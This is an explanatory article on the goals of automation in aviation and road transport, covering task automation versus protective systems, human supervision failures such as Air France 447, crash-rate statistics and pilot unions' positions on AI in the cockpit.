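# Replacing human tasks or improving safety: the goals of automation in aviation and road transport

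## What is the difference between automating a task and designing for safety?

Automation in aircraft and road vehicles serves two main purposes. Task automation takes over what a pilot or driver does in normal operation, such as holding a course, a speed or a lane. It dates back to at least 1914, when Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot in Paris. Protective systems warn or act only when an accident is near. Toyota (2020) dates its first radar-based protective system to 2003. Airlines, pilots' unions, carmakers and regulators disagree about which purpose deserves the effort and how much of the job should stay with a person. Their disagreement is hard to follow because the same equipment can serve both purposes.

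A radar in the nose of a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and a computer can use these measurements to control the brakes. In adaptive cruise control, the driver sets a speed and a following distance, and the car continuously adjusts its speed to the traffic, so the driver no longer has to maintain the gap. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses the same radar and brakes but may do nothing noticeable for years. It brakes when the computer predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted, and the driver resumes all of the driving a moment later.

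SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of much of the car industry's vocabulary, makes the same distinction. Adaptive cruise control counts as driving automation because it performs part of the driving "on a sustained basis". Emergency braking does not count, because it intervenes only momentarily and does not change the driver's role.

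### Starting from the job, or starting from the accident

An engineer who sets out to automate a task begins by listing the parts of the job. Driving on a motorway includes steering within the lane, choosing a speed, keeping a distance, reading signs, checking mirrors and predicting what a van on the slip road will do. The engineer then asks whether a machine could do each part well enough and cheaply enough. Steering and keeping a distance pass this test, but predicting what the van will do may not. The machine takes over the parts that pass, while the driver keeps the rest and must also monitor the machine, which was not part of the original job.

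Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job go to the human and which to the machine. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a system's designer to specify this division, on the grounds that responsibility moves from the operator to the designer whenever automation does what people used to do.

Designers can follow that procedure without considering accidents. Safety is a requirement applied at the end, that the new division of work should be no more dangerous than the old one.

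Designing for safety reverses the order by starting from the accident, such as a rear-end collision. Engineers collect cases and reconstruct how they unfold. For example, the car ahead brakes while the driver behind is looking at a phone, the gap closes, and the driver brakes too late or too gently. The engineers then identify what could have interrupted that sequence, such as a longer gap, a warning, or earlier and harder braking. They consider who or what should supply the remedy only after that. It might be a better-trained driver, a highway engineer, or a computer connected to the brakes. Once the remedy is in use, someone has to count these collisions to see whether they have become rarer.

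Toyota describes much of this loop in its white paper on automated driving. The company uses investigation data to analyse the causes of collisions and injuries, simulates crashes with a computer model of the human body, tests new technology on real vehicles before launch, and then assesses the crashes that still occur. It also divides remedies among people, vehicles and the traffic environment, so possible remedies include driver education and better-built roads, which involve no automation.

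In the summer of 2018, a Lexus test car belonging to Toyota Research Institute was caught in a three-car crash on a California interstate. In *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES*, Pratt (2019) said the car was in manual mode, with its self-driving software off and its sensors recording. Nobody was hurt. According to Toyota's announcement for the same show, engineers used the data to build a simulation, let the software work through its options, and re-created the scene on a test track with real vehicles and a soft dummy car. The best option was to accelerate quickly away from the encroaching vehicles, which a system built only to brake could not have done.

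But the engineers had asked whether a future Toyota safety system could have avoided the crash, which settled in advance who or what should act. A strict accident-first analysis would have left open whether the cheapest remedy was a change to the other two cars or to the road.

### Two questions that the debate merges

The choice between automating a task and designing for safety is separate from the choice of whether to keep the human, though the two are easily confused. The first depends on whether the designers want fewer accidents or something else, such as lower cost, more comfort or more capacity. The second is whether the machine supports the person or takes over. Designers with either aim can choose either role for the machine.

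| | Aim: fewer accidents | Aim: another gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine supports the human** | Automatic emergency braking in a car | Adaptive cruise control in a car (comfort) |
| **Machine replaces the human** | Emergency system that lands a light aircraft after its pilot collapses | Airliner with one pilot at the controls in cruise while the other rests (crew cost) |

An emergency landing system takes no work away from a healthy pilot. If the pilot can no longer fly, however, it replaces them completely to prevent a crash, choosing an airport, flying the approach and landing. Automating part of one pilot's work for part of an airliner's flight replaces much less, but its main attraction is economic, although the airline must also keep the flight safe.

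Driverless taxis span the bottom row. In *Hit the Road, Mac*, Farrah (2026) testified to a Senate committee for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the American lobby for driverless vehicles. He called road safety the industry's primary goal, but also cited better access to transport, more efficient supply chains, new jobs and economic growth. Having several aims is not improper, but a company's stated aim does not establish what its product achieves, and a commercial motive does not prove that the product is unsafe.

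Farrah also relies on the common argument that human error contributes to most serious crashes, so vehicles that remove the human driver will prevent them. But the role of human error in crashes doesn't determine which row of the table to choose. When a driver looking at a phone is about to hit the car ahead, emergency braking addresses that error without replacing the driver. Preferring replacement also requires data showing that the machine will make fewer errors than a supported driver would.

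### Who does what in the cockpit and in the car

An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or by giving instructions to the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the instruments, usually handles the radio, reads checklists, and speaks up when something departs from the plan. The roles don't depend on rank, and the captain and first officer commonly swap them between flights. When the autopilot is on, both pilots mostly supervise, but one of them has the specific job of catching what the other misses, a role that doesn't exist in a car.

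In its roadmap, the FAA states that artificial intelligence "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". It draws this distinction because a pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may expect it to fail the way a colleague does, although its modes and malfunctions are notably different, and because a system cannot be accountable for anything. Toyota's white paper, by contrast, calls car and driver "teammates".

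SAE International's standard for cars defines six levels of driving automation according to who performs which part of the driving. The summary below combines the standard's level names with the plain-language chart that Toyota reprints.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Warnings and momentary help at most | Drives |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises |
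| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steering and speed together | Supervises throughout and steps in as needed |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | All of the driving, in limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4, High Driving Automation | All of the driving, in limited conditions | Has no driving role while it is on |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | All of the driving, in all conditions | Has no driving role while it is on |

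Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems. A takeover is when a person resumes control, either by choice or because the system prompts them to. A Level 4 system never needs one. The level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 on the next street.

The levels describe how much of the driving task a car automates, though readers often take them for a ranking of safety. A car with clumsy steering assistance and cruise control is at Level 2, above a car whose only automation is excellent emergency braking, which is at Level 0. From Level 3 upwards, the distinction between task automation and protective systems also becomes less clear, because SAE International treats avoiding crashes as part of what a complete automated driving system has to do.

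The SAE levels of driving automation describe the role that a design assigns to a person, not how that person behaves. SAE International gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. This distinction matters for human oversight, which is a person's ability and duty to watch an automated system, judge what it does and intervene in time. A standard or a user manual can assign the duty, but the ability depends on the person's attention and training, the display and the time available to respond.

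### Guardian and Chauffeur

Unlike most manufacturers, Toyota has made this choice explicit. Its white paper names "two related but distinct objectives", safer driving and better access to convenient mobility, and pairs them with two concepts. Chauffeur drives by itself, for people who cannot or do not want to drive. In 2019, Gill Pratt, then head of Toyota Research Institute, described the goal of Chauffeur on Toyota's website as a vehicle that drives "ultimately without human oversight or fallback responsibility". Guardian leaves the driver in control and steps in when an accident threatens. Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Takes Multi-Pronged Approach to Autonomoy* quotes Pratt calling the pair "a perpendicular axis to the levels".

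The two concepts shared equipment, as cruise control and emergency braking do. In 2017 the institute showed a research car, Platform 2.1, that could run in either mode using the same sensors and software (Robotics and Automation News, 2017).

Toyota intended Guardian to do much more than brake. Its engineers borrowed an idea from fighter jets, in which the pilot's stick does not move the control surfaces directly. A flight computer translates the pilot's intention thousands of times a second and keeps the aircraft within limits it can survive. Toyota's equivalent for cars, called blended envelope control, would combine the driver's steering and pedal inputs with the software's, so that control never switches abruptly between them. Toyota conceded that this is much harder on the road. A jet's limits come from the physics of the aircraft, while a car's also depend on what everyone nearby is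 about to do, which the software has to perceive and predict. Toyota placed Guardian on a spectrum that ranged from lane-departure warnings and emergency braking to a human-driven car that would never be responsible for a crash.

Toyota favoured Guardian mainly because it could save more lives sooner. Chauffeur would have to handle the social side of traffic, and the public would have to accept deaths caused by machines, whereas Guardian could leave the social judgement to the driver. The white paper also argues against the Chauffeur model on the grounds that people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. This objection applies to the intermediate stage, where the car drives and a person supervises, rather than to a finished Chauffeur, which would give the human nothing to watch. The same paper announces a product of this intermediate kind, a Level 2 highway system called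 Teammate, planned for 2021.

The two concepts also overlapped. Toyota intended Guardian to check other companies' self-driving software as well as human drivers, so in some vehicles a protective system would have backed up a replacement for the driver. According to the white paper, Guardian would be standard equipment on the e-Palette, an electric shuttle, and a backup on a fleet of Sienna minivans that would drive themselves with Uber's system from 2021.

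Toyota's e-Palette went on sale in September 2025. It can be fitted with a Level 2 system made by other firms, and Level 4 is planned for fiscal year 2027. The announcement describes redundant systems and a standard interface for outside software but does not mention Guardian by name (Toyota, 2025). Toyota Research Institute had meanwhile kept working on driver support. At a track demonstration, journalists could ask a chatbot how well they had driven and how to improve (Toyota Research Institute, 2023).

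Toyota looked to another company for Chauffeur, reaching a preliminary agreement with Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, in April 2025. *Toyota and Waymo outline strategic partnership to advance autonomous driving deployment*, the release as carried by Automotive World, presents Toyota Safety Sense, a widely fitted package of warnings and emergency braking, as the example of Toyota's own safety technology. At the end of October 2026, the companies announced that Toyota will build Level 4 versions of its bZ4X electric car at its Takaoka plant, install Waymo's equipment there, and begin testing in Japan in 2027 (Toyota, 2026). They are still only exploring what to do for privately owned cars. The distinction therefore survives in what Toyota makes, between Safety Sense and the cars for Waymo's taxis. These announcements give no launch date for the more ambitious form of Guardian, which Toyota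 had expected to arrive first.

### Measuring whether travel became safer

Safety researchers use rates because accident counts also depend on the amount of travel. A rate is the number of events of a defined kind divided by exposure, which is usually measured in miles for cars and in flight hours or departures for aircraft. The choice of measure can affect comparisons. Most airliner accidents happen around take-off and landing, so a longer flight adds many hours but little risk, and long flights look safer relative to short ones per hour than per departure.

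A crash rate then has to be compared with a baseline. Farrah uses the industry's own figures for San Francisco, where Waymo's vehicles had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles, against 8.04 for human-driven vehicles on the city's surface streets. Waymo's rate is 89 percent lower. Over the 29.88 million driverless miles he reports for the city, the two rates would produce about 26 and 240 crashes, respectively.

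A comparison of crash rates between driverless and human-driven cars is reliable only to the extent that the two sets of data are alike. They should cover the same kinds of road and similar hours and weather, and use the same definition of an injury crash, with similar chances that a crash is reported. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while a robotaxi's sensors record nearly everything. The age of the human-driven cars also matters when deciding whether to replace drivers or support them, because a baseline drawn from all traffic includes old cars without emergency braking. A fairer comparison for a new driverless car is a new car with a human driver and good protective systems. A driverless fleet could beat the all-traffic baseline by a wide margin and the new-car baseline by much less.

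Safety is even harder to demonstrate for rare events such as deaths. If a fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in N miles is about e^(−rN). That chance is 5 percent when rN ≈ 3, so N miles without a death establish, with 95 percent confidence, only that the fleet's rate is below about 3/N. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet's death rate is no higher would take nearly 300 million miles without a death. By May 2025, the members of Farrah's association had driven just over 145 million miles in total. Researchers therefore rely on injury crashes and insurance claims, which accumulate faster, and have to assume that deaths follow the same pattern.

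This problem is extreme for airlines. They have only a handful of fatal accidents a year worldwide, in tens of millions of flights, so a new crewing arrangement on a few routes could run for years without a crash even if it were considerably more dangerous. Because accident counts alone cannot show that the arrangement is safe, engineers and regulators have to rely on simulator trials, incident reports and estimated failure probabilities. Under certification guidance, the probability of a failure that would destroy a large airliner should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

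Comparisons between automated and human driving also depend on which human drivers are used. An average crash rate includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a machine can beat that average while handling some situations worse than an attentive person would. In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a different baseline, a computer model of a "careful and competent" driver. According to IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026), the researchers compared the model with real people in three situations: a car ahead that brakes suddenly, an oncoming car that enters the lane, and a car that fails to give way. The model's braking times were realistic, and its choices between braking and steering were similar to those people made.

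With a model of this sort, researchers can test how a vehicle handles one dangerous moment without waiting for it to drive millions of miles. The model cannot show how often the vehicle gets into such moments, so the rates are still necessary. Waymo also helped to build the model against which it measures its own cars, though outsiders should be able to examine it because the company plans to release it under an academic licence, according to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*.

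## What happens to the human's job when part of it is automated?

One way to allocate functions between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed in general terms what people and the machines of the day each did better. Ten American psychologists wrote it for a government board that was planning a new air traffic control system, and engineers have used versions of its list ever since.

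| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deduction, including calculation |
| Reasoning from cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
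| Judgement | |

Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious than a literal reading of their list, which would mean automating everything on the right and leaving the rest to people. They wrote that they could not foresee what later machines would do, and machines can now do several of the things listed on the left. By 1962 Fitts was calling the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading", according to *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

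A few pages before the list, the psychologists had explained why this division of work could go wrong. Suppose machines guide the aircraft and a person watches in case they break down. That person can take over sensibly only if they already know where the traffic is, so they have to stay alert and informed all day with almost nothing to do. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor monitors and proposed that people do the work and machines check it, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways already worked this way, with men keeping the trains moving and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions.

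The psychologists offered this as a hypothesis to test. They conceded that men monitored electrical substations, apparently well enough. The chairman of the committee behind the report warned that some readers would dispute the point.

### The job that is left over

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers who regard the operator as unreliable will automate everything they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, whether or not people are good at them. Automating the easy parts of a job can also make the hard parts harder, because the easy parts kept the operator in practice and aware of what the plant was doing. The paper is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from flight decks.

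The human usually keeps two tasks, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge considered monitoring impossible in principle for some systems. If a computer was given the job because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable, using the human judgement that the designers had found inadequate.

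Charles Billings, a physician and researcher at NASA, responded to this kind of worry in 1991 with design principles he called human-centred automation. He reasoned that the pilot is responsible for the flight and so must be in command, which is possible only if the automation keeps the pilot involved and informed. The automation must therefore behave predictably, and the pilot and the automation should monitor each other. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, highlight one of his arrangements, management by consent, in which the machine acts only after the pilot agrees. Having to agree forces the pilot to keep some awareness of what is going on, whereas if the machine acts unless the pilot objects, a pilot who has lost track of the flight doesn't have to do anything.

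Automation is also usually a matter of degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For example, an airliner's collision-avoidance system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out which are on a converging path, and tells the pilots to climb or descend. On most aircraft the pilots then fly the manoeuvre by hand, but on some newer ones the autopilot can fly it. To choose among such options, the designer first considers how each would affect the person's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill, then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would cause.

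Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to all such methods. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that dividing up the work assumes a machine can take over one task and leave everything else unchanged. In their view, automation transforms the work, and people adapt their skills and routines to it. A pilot who hands the steering to an autopilot acquires new work, such as programming it, checking what it is set to do and noticing when it stops doing that. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask instead about people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

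de Winter and Dodou defend the old list against this. Somebody still has to decide whether the car or the driver applies the brakes, and theories about teamwork between people and machines give no explicit answer, whereas the list does. They also point out that the 1951 report anticipated much of what its critics said later, including the loss of skill. But the decision that the list helps with is only the first one. A machine may brake better than a person, and the pair may still do worse if the person, freed from braking, stops looking at the road. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and traces the trouble to the comparison itself. Fitts's three remedies were training, design and automation, and on this account engineers used them partly to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them.

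### How supervision fails

Several different things can go wrong when a person supervises automation, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Vigilance falls even when the person is trying. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report the occasional double step. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. Bainbridge concluded that nobody, however motivated, can watch for a rare abnormality for much longer than half an hour, so an alarm has to do it. Someone must then notice if the alarm has failed. Plant managers often made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

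People over-rely on a system when they trust it beyond what it can do in the situation at hand. A supervisor who has seen a system work properly for months checks it less, which is reasonable up to a point. Trust that matches the system's abilities is called calibrated trust. An over-reliant person may fail to act because no warning came, or may follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Requiring a person's consent before the system acts does not necessarily prevent this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and stop to ask permission. People who receive many such requests begin to approve them without much attention. The paper bases its argument on earlier studies, including Bainbridge's, and does not report a new experiment.

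Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency and situation awareness "folk models", familiar terms that relabel what happened. Defenders of the four-stage framework replied that experimenters can measure both states through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, separately from the person's performance.

Mode confusion can affect even someone who is alert and suitably sceptical. Automation often has several modes in which the same control does different things. On early Airbus A320s, one knob set either the angle or the vertical speed of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who wanted a descent of 3.3 degrees but had left the system in vertical-speed mode could command 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep at approach speed, and the autopilot would follow that command accurately. Watching more closely helps only if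 the pilot looks at the display that shows the mode.

Operators lose manual skills they don't use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may control it like a novice, and will have to take over when something has broken and the plant needs more skill than usual. People also recall knowledge poorly when they seldom use it, and classroom teaching without practice is no substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which their successors would never acquire. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

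It is harder to say how much skill airline pilots have lost. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest North American pilots' union, takes the risk seriously. Its first vice president, Wendy Morse, a Boeing 787 captain, has urged pilots to "go back to our roots" by flying by hand throughout their careers (Ewing, *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills*). Her advice is a professional judgement, given without any measurement of decline. The phase of flight in which pilots practise may also matter more than the total amount of practice. A pilot who hand-flies most take-offs and landings can still have almost no experience of hand-flying at cruising altitude, where the air is thin and the aircraft responds differently.

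Finally, a person may take over promptly and skilfully and still not know what is happening. An operator in continuous control maintains a mental picture of the process, which includes predictions and partly formed decisions as well as readings. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do so. In a 1947 experiment that Fitts and colleagues cite, disoriented pilots who suddenly saw their instruments took about a second and a half to begin moving the controls, but working out why the autopilot has disconnected can take much longer.

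### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit at 35,000 feet with the autopilot on. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent airspeed readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected, and an alarm sounded. The flight-control computers switched to a mode that lacked the usual protection against a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

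The aircraft was still flying normally. The crew needed to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until the speed readings recovered, which took about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled, and he kept pulling back for much of the descent. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

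France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in 2012 that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, a specific case of the skill problem. The crew also had to work out what was happening from scratch, at night, while the instruments disagreed. Feedback from the aircraft made this harder. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back.

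Air France 447 is a poor example of failing vigilance, because the co-pilots were awake and noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected. The autopilot also failed in the way Bainbridge recommends, obviously and with an alarm, so an alarm isn't enough to make a handover safe. The accident also doesn't show how often sudden handovers end badly. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings at altitude in similar circumstances and kept control.

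### What the experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to test whether more automation generally makes takeovers worse, which a single accident cannot show. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. More automation meant that the machine either handled a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action after analysing the information, or did more within a stage.

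Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by outcome, counting a difference only if it was statistically significant. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
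|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it broke down. The benefit was clear, but the evidence of harm was weaker, because only five of the nine experiments found worse takeovers with more automation. The figures for awareness and workload were statistically borderline.

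Onnasch and colleagues also looked separately at six experiments in which the extra automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In these, the benefit in routine work rose to +0.68, and the harm to performance after a failure grew to −0.90. The proposed explanation, which is plausible, is that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation. If it is right, designers should prefer systems that inform to systems that decide wherever a person may have to take over. But the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because, judging by the results for each experiment, only two of the six measured a return to manual control, and Onnasch co-authored both.

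Tau is also based on rank order, so a value of −0.34 shows that takeovers tended to get worse but doesn't show by how much. Most participants were students, and only three experiments used experts such as pilots and controllers. None of the experiments trained people by letting them experience failures beforehand.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results carry over to complex workplaces at all. They argue that large technical systems differ in kind from laboratory tasks and that nobody can deduce their behavior from the degree of automation, so researchers should study real work first and draw principles from it. Wickens, who worked on both the four-stage framework and the meta-analysis, maintains in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that the trade-off can still guide design if researchers refine it. The evidence seems good enough for a designer to expect the trade-off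 and look for it, but not to predict its size in a particular cockpit.

Some of Bainbridge's sources already pointed to conditions in which automation helps the person. In one experiment, manual control was better when people had a single task, but an autopilot improved overall control in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots in an emergency planned further ahead with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think.

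Research on drivers is similarly mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found an unsuitable mental workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. The difference may partly depend on what drivers do with the attention that automation frees, since *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports worse awareness than in manual driving when drivers turn to other tasks.

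Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI was the better of the two, but the combination gained where it was not. These findings bear on the assumption behind much human oversight that adding a person can only help, when a supervisor can also overrule a machine that was right. However, the studies did not examine pilots waiting to take over.

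### When better automation adds little safety

A calculation with invented figures shows how the trade-off affects accidents. Suppose that automation fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and that the supervisor misses 10 percent of these failures, each miss causing an accident. The accident rate is the failure rate times the share missed, 1/10,000 × 0.1, or one accident in 100,000 hours.

Now the developer makes the automation ten times more reliable. Failures become so rare that the supervisor loses practice and stops expecting them, and the share of failures missed rises to 50 percent. The accident rate is now 1/100,000 × 0.5 per hour, or one accident in 200,000 hours, so travel is only twice as safe as before.

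| Dangerous failures | Share missed | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 hours | 10% | One in 100,000 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 50% | One in 200,000 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 100% | One in 100,000 hours |
| One in 10 million hours | 100% | One in 10 million hours |

In the third row the supervisor catches no failures, which cancels out the improvement in the machine and leaves the accident rate where it started. Where a system depends more on a good supervisor, making supervision dull does more harm and can even increase accidents. If the original supervisor had missed only 1 percent of failures, the original rate would have been one accident in a million hours. Making the automation ten times more reliable while misses rose to 50 percent would then have made accidents five times as frequent.

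The multiplication is valid only if the remaining failures are as easy to catch as the old ones. Developers tend to fix common and well-understood faults first, so those that remain may be stranger and harder to recognise, and even an attentive supervisor would then miss a larger share of them. The multiplication also leaves out accidents that supervisors cause by intervening when they should not.

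If the roles are reversed and a person operates the vehicle, making a potentially fatal error once in 10,000 hours, while a protective system fails to prevent 10 percent of these errors, the accident rate is again one in 100,000 hours. But if better training makes the person's errors ten times rarer, the accident rate also falls tenfold, to one in a million hours, because a computer doesn't become bored when it has nothing to do. The person also stays in practice. They may still come to rely on the protective system. If drivers take more risks because the car will brake for them, and their errors double, the original accident rate doubles too.

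The calculation so far leaves out the accidents that a guard can cause by intervening when nothing is wrong. Suppose it intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these interventions causes an accident, for example because a car brakes hard with a lorry close behind. This adds one accident per million hours, which is few compared with the ten that the guard fails to prevent. If it intervenes needlessly once in 100 hours, however, it causes as many accidents as it fails to prevent, and the total rate doubles to one in 50,000 hours.

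When the guard only warns and leaves the person to respond, false alarms can do harm by teaching people to ignore it. At one needless alarm in 1,000 hours, the guard would give ten false warnings in 10,000 hours and about 0.9 genuine ones, so only about one warning in twelve would be real. If people came to ignore half of all warnings, the accident rate would rise from one in 100,000 hours to about one in 18,000. Engineers can make the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. A good guard must therefore act at the right times, which is easier for a simple danger such as a stationary car directly ahead than for a pedestrian who may or may not step off the kerb.

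This doesn't prove that a person should always operate while a machine guards. The automation in the table's final row fails dangerously once in 10 million hours. If the supervisor misses every failure, the accident rate is still only one in 10 million hours, a hundred times lower than in the arrangement at the start. A supervisor who is eager to intervene might make things worse, since one fatal mistaken override in a million hours would raise the rate about tenfold. Bainbridge accepted that some failures develop too fast for any person to help. In those cases she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

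Her ironies matter most when automation is reliable enough for people to stop paying attention but not reliable enough to run without them. It is difficult to know when a system has become reliable enough to run alone. By the same statistical rule that applies to traffic deaths, a developer who wanted to be 95 percent confident that dangerous failures happen less than once in 10 million hours would need about 30 million hours without one, with no important changes to the software during that time.

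## What do pilot and driver organisations want from automation?

Organisations of professional pilots and drivers mostly say automation should assist people, not replace them. They agree much less about which systems count as assistance. Pilots' unions attach conditions even to software that only gives advice, and many truck drivers object to compulsory automatic emergency braking, although it leaves the driver in charge.

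### What pilots ask of software in the cockpit

Airline pilots have the most detailed position, set out in the December 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), a federation of pilots' unions in Europe, issued it jointly with its worldwide equivalent, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA).

The two federations want an AI system to present options to the pilot, never a single outcome. The system should show how it selected the options and its level of confidence in them. The pilot then picks one, or none, and starts any action. If automation carries the action out, the pilot must be able to override it. After an engine failure over the ocean, for example, such a system might list three airports with the weather and runway length at each, and the crew would decide where to go.

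These conditions respond to known weaknesses of supervision. As with Billings's management by consent, having to choose keeps the pilot aware of the situation. A stated level of confidence helps pilots calibrate their trust if the number is accurate. When a system reports 90 percent confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten. Developers can check this for common events, but for rare events, when a crew would need the help most, they have few cases to check it against.

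Taken literally, the joint paper's rule would forbid an AI system from pulling an airliner up by itself seconds before it hit a mountain, even if the pilots had no time to choose. Conventional software already acts without the pilots' approval in comparable situations, as when an Airbus's flight-control computers keep the aircraft from stalling. In a separate position on systems that influence the flight path, IFALPA asks that pilots stay aware of such systems and be able to override or disengage them instantly. This position is easier to apply to emergencies because it allows a system to act before the pilots do.

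Pilots have reason to insist on the override. In October 2008, a faulty unit sent false readings to the flight-control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330, and the computers twice pushed the nose down suddenly, injuring more than 100 people. In 2021, the European Cockpit Association's *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations* listed the flight among several in which technology had compromised safety and the crew had prevented a disaster.

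On liability, the joint paper says an AI system should have the same authority and legal standing as any other aircraft system. If pilots share decisions with software and nobody knows who is responsible, pilots may choose the action that is easiest to defend afterwards rather than the safest one. This is a plausible prediction about incentives. Having the software offer options would not remove the problem, because a pilot who rejects the option with the highest stated confidence and then has an accident will have to explain that choice to investigators.

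The federations also want AI systems to go through normal certification without exemption. They consider "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Requiring traceable decisions would exclude some systems however well they performed in tests, because engineers can measure how often a large neural network is right far more easily than they can explain a particular answer. In their joint paper, the federations also criticise regulators' efforts to build "trust" in AI, which they think should result from certification and training.

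The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found similar worries when it surveyed 231 aviation professionals about the ethics of AI. Respondents rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight hypothetical uses, and the average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. However, two-thirds rejected at least one use. Their concerns included the limits of the technology, data protection, accountability and the loss of skills. A sample of this size is only a rough guide to opinion in the industry, but the results suggest that people in aviation judge each use of AI separately.

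### Two pilots, whatever the software can do

The unions are less flexible about crew numbers. They want two pilots at the controls for the whole flight and oppose two proposals that would allow one. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), an airliner would have only one pilot. Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that some can sleep while two fly. If one pilot were enough in cruise, airlines could fly some of those routes with a crew of two.

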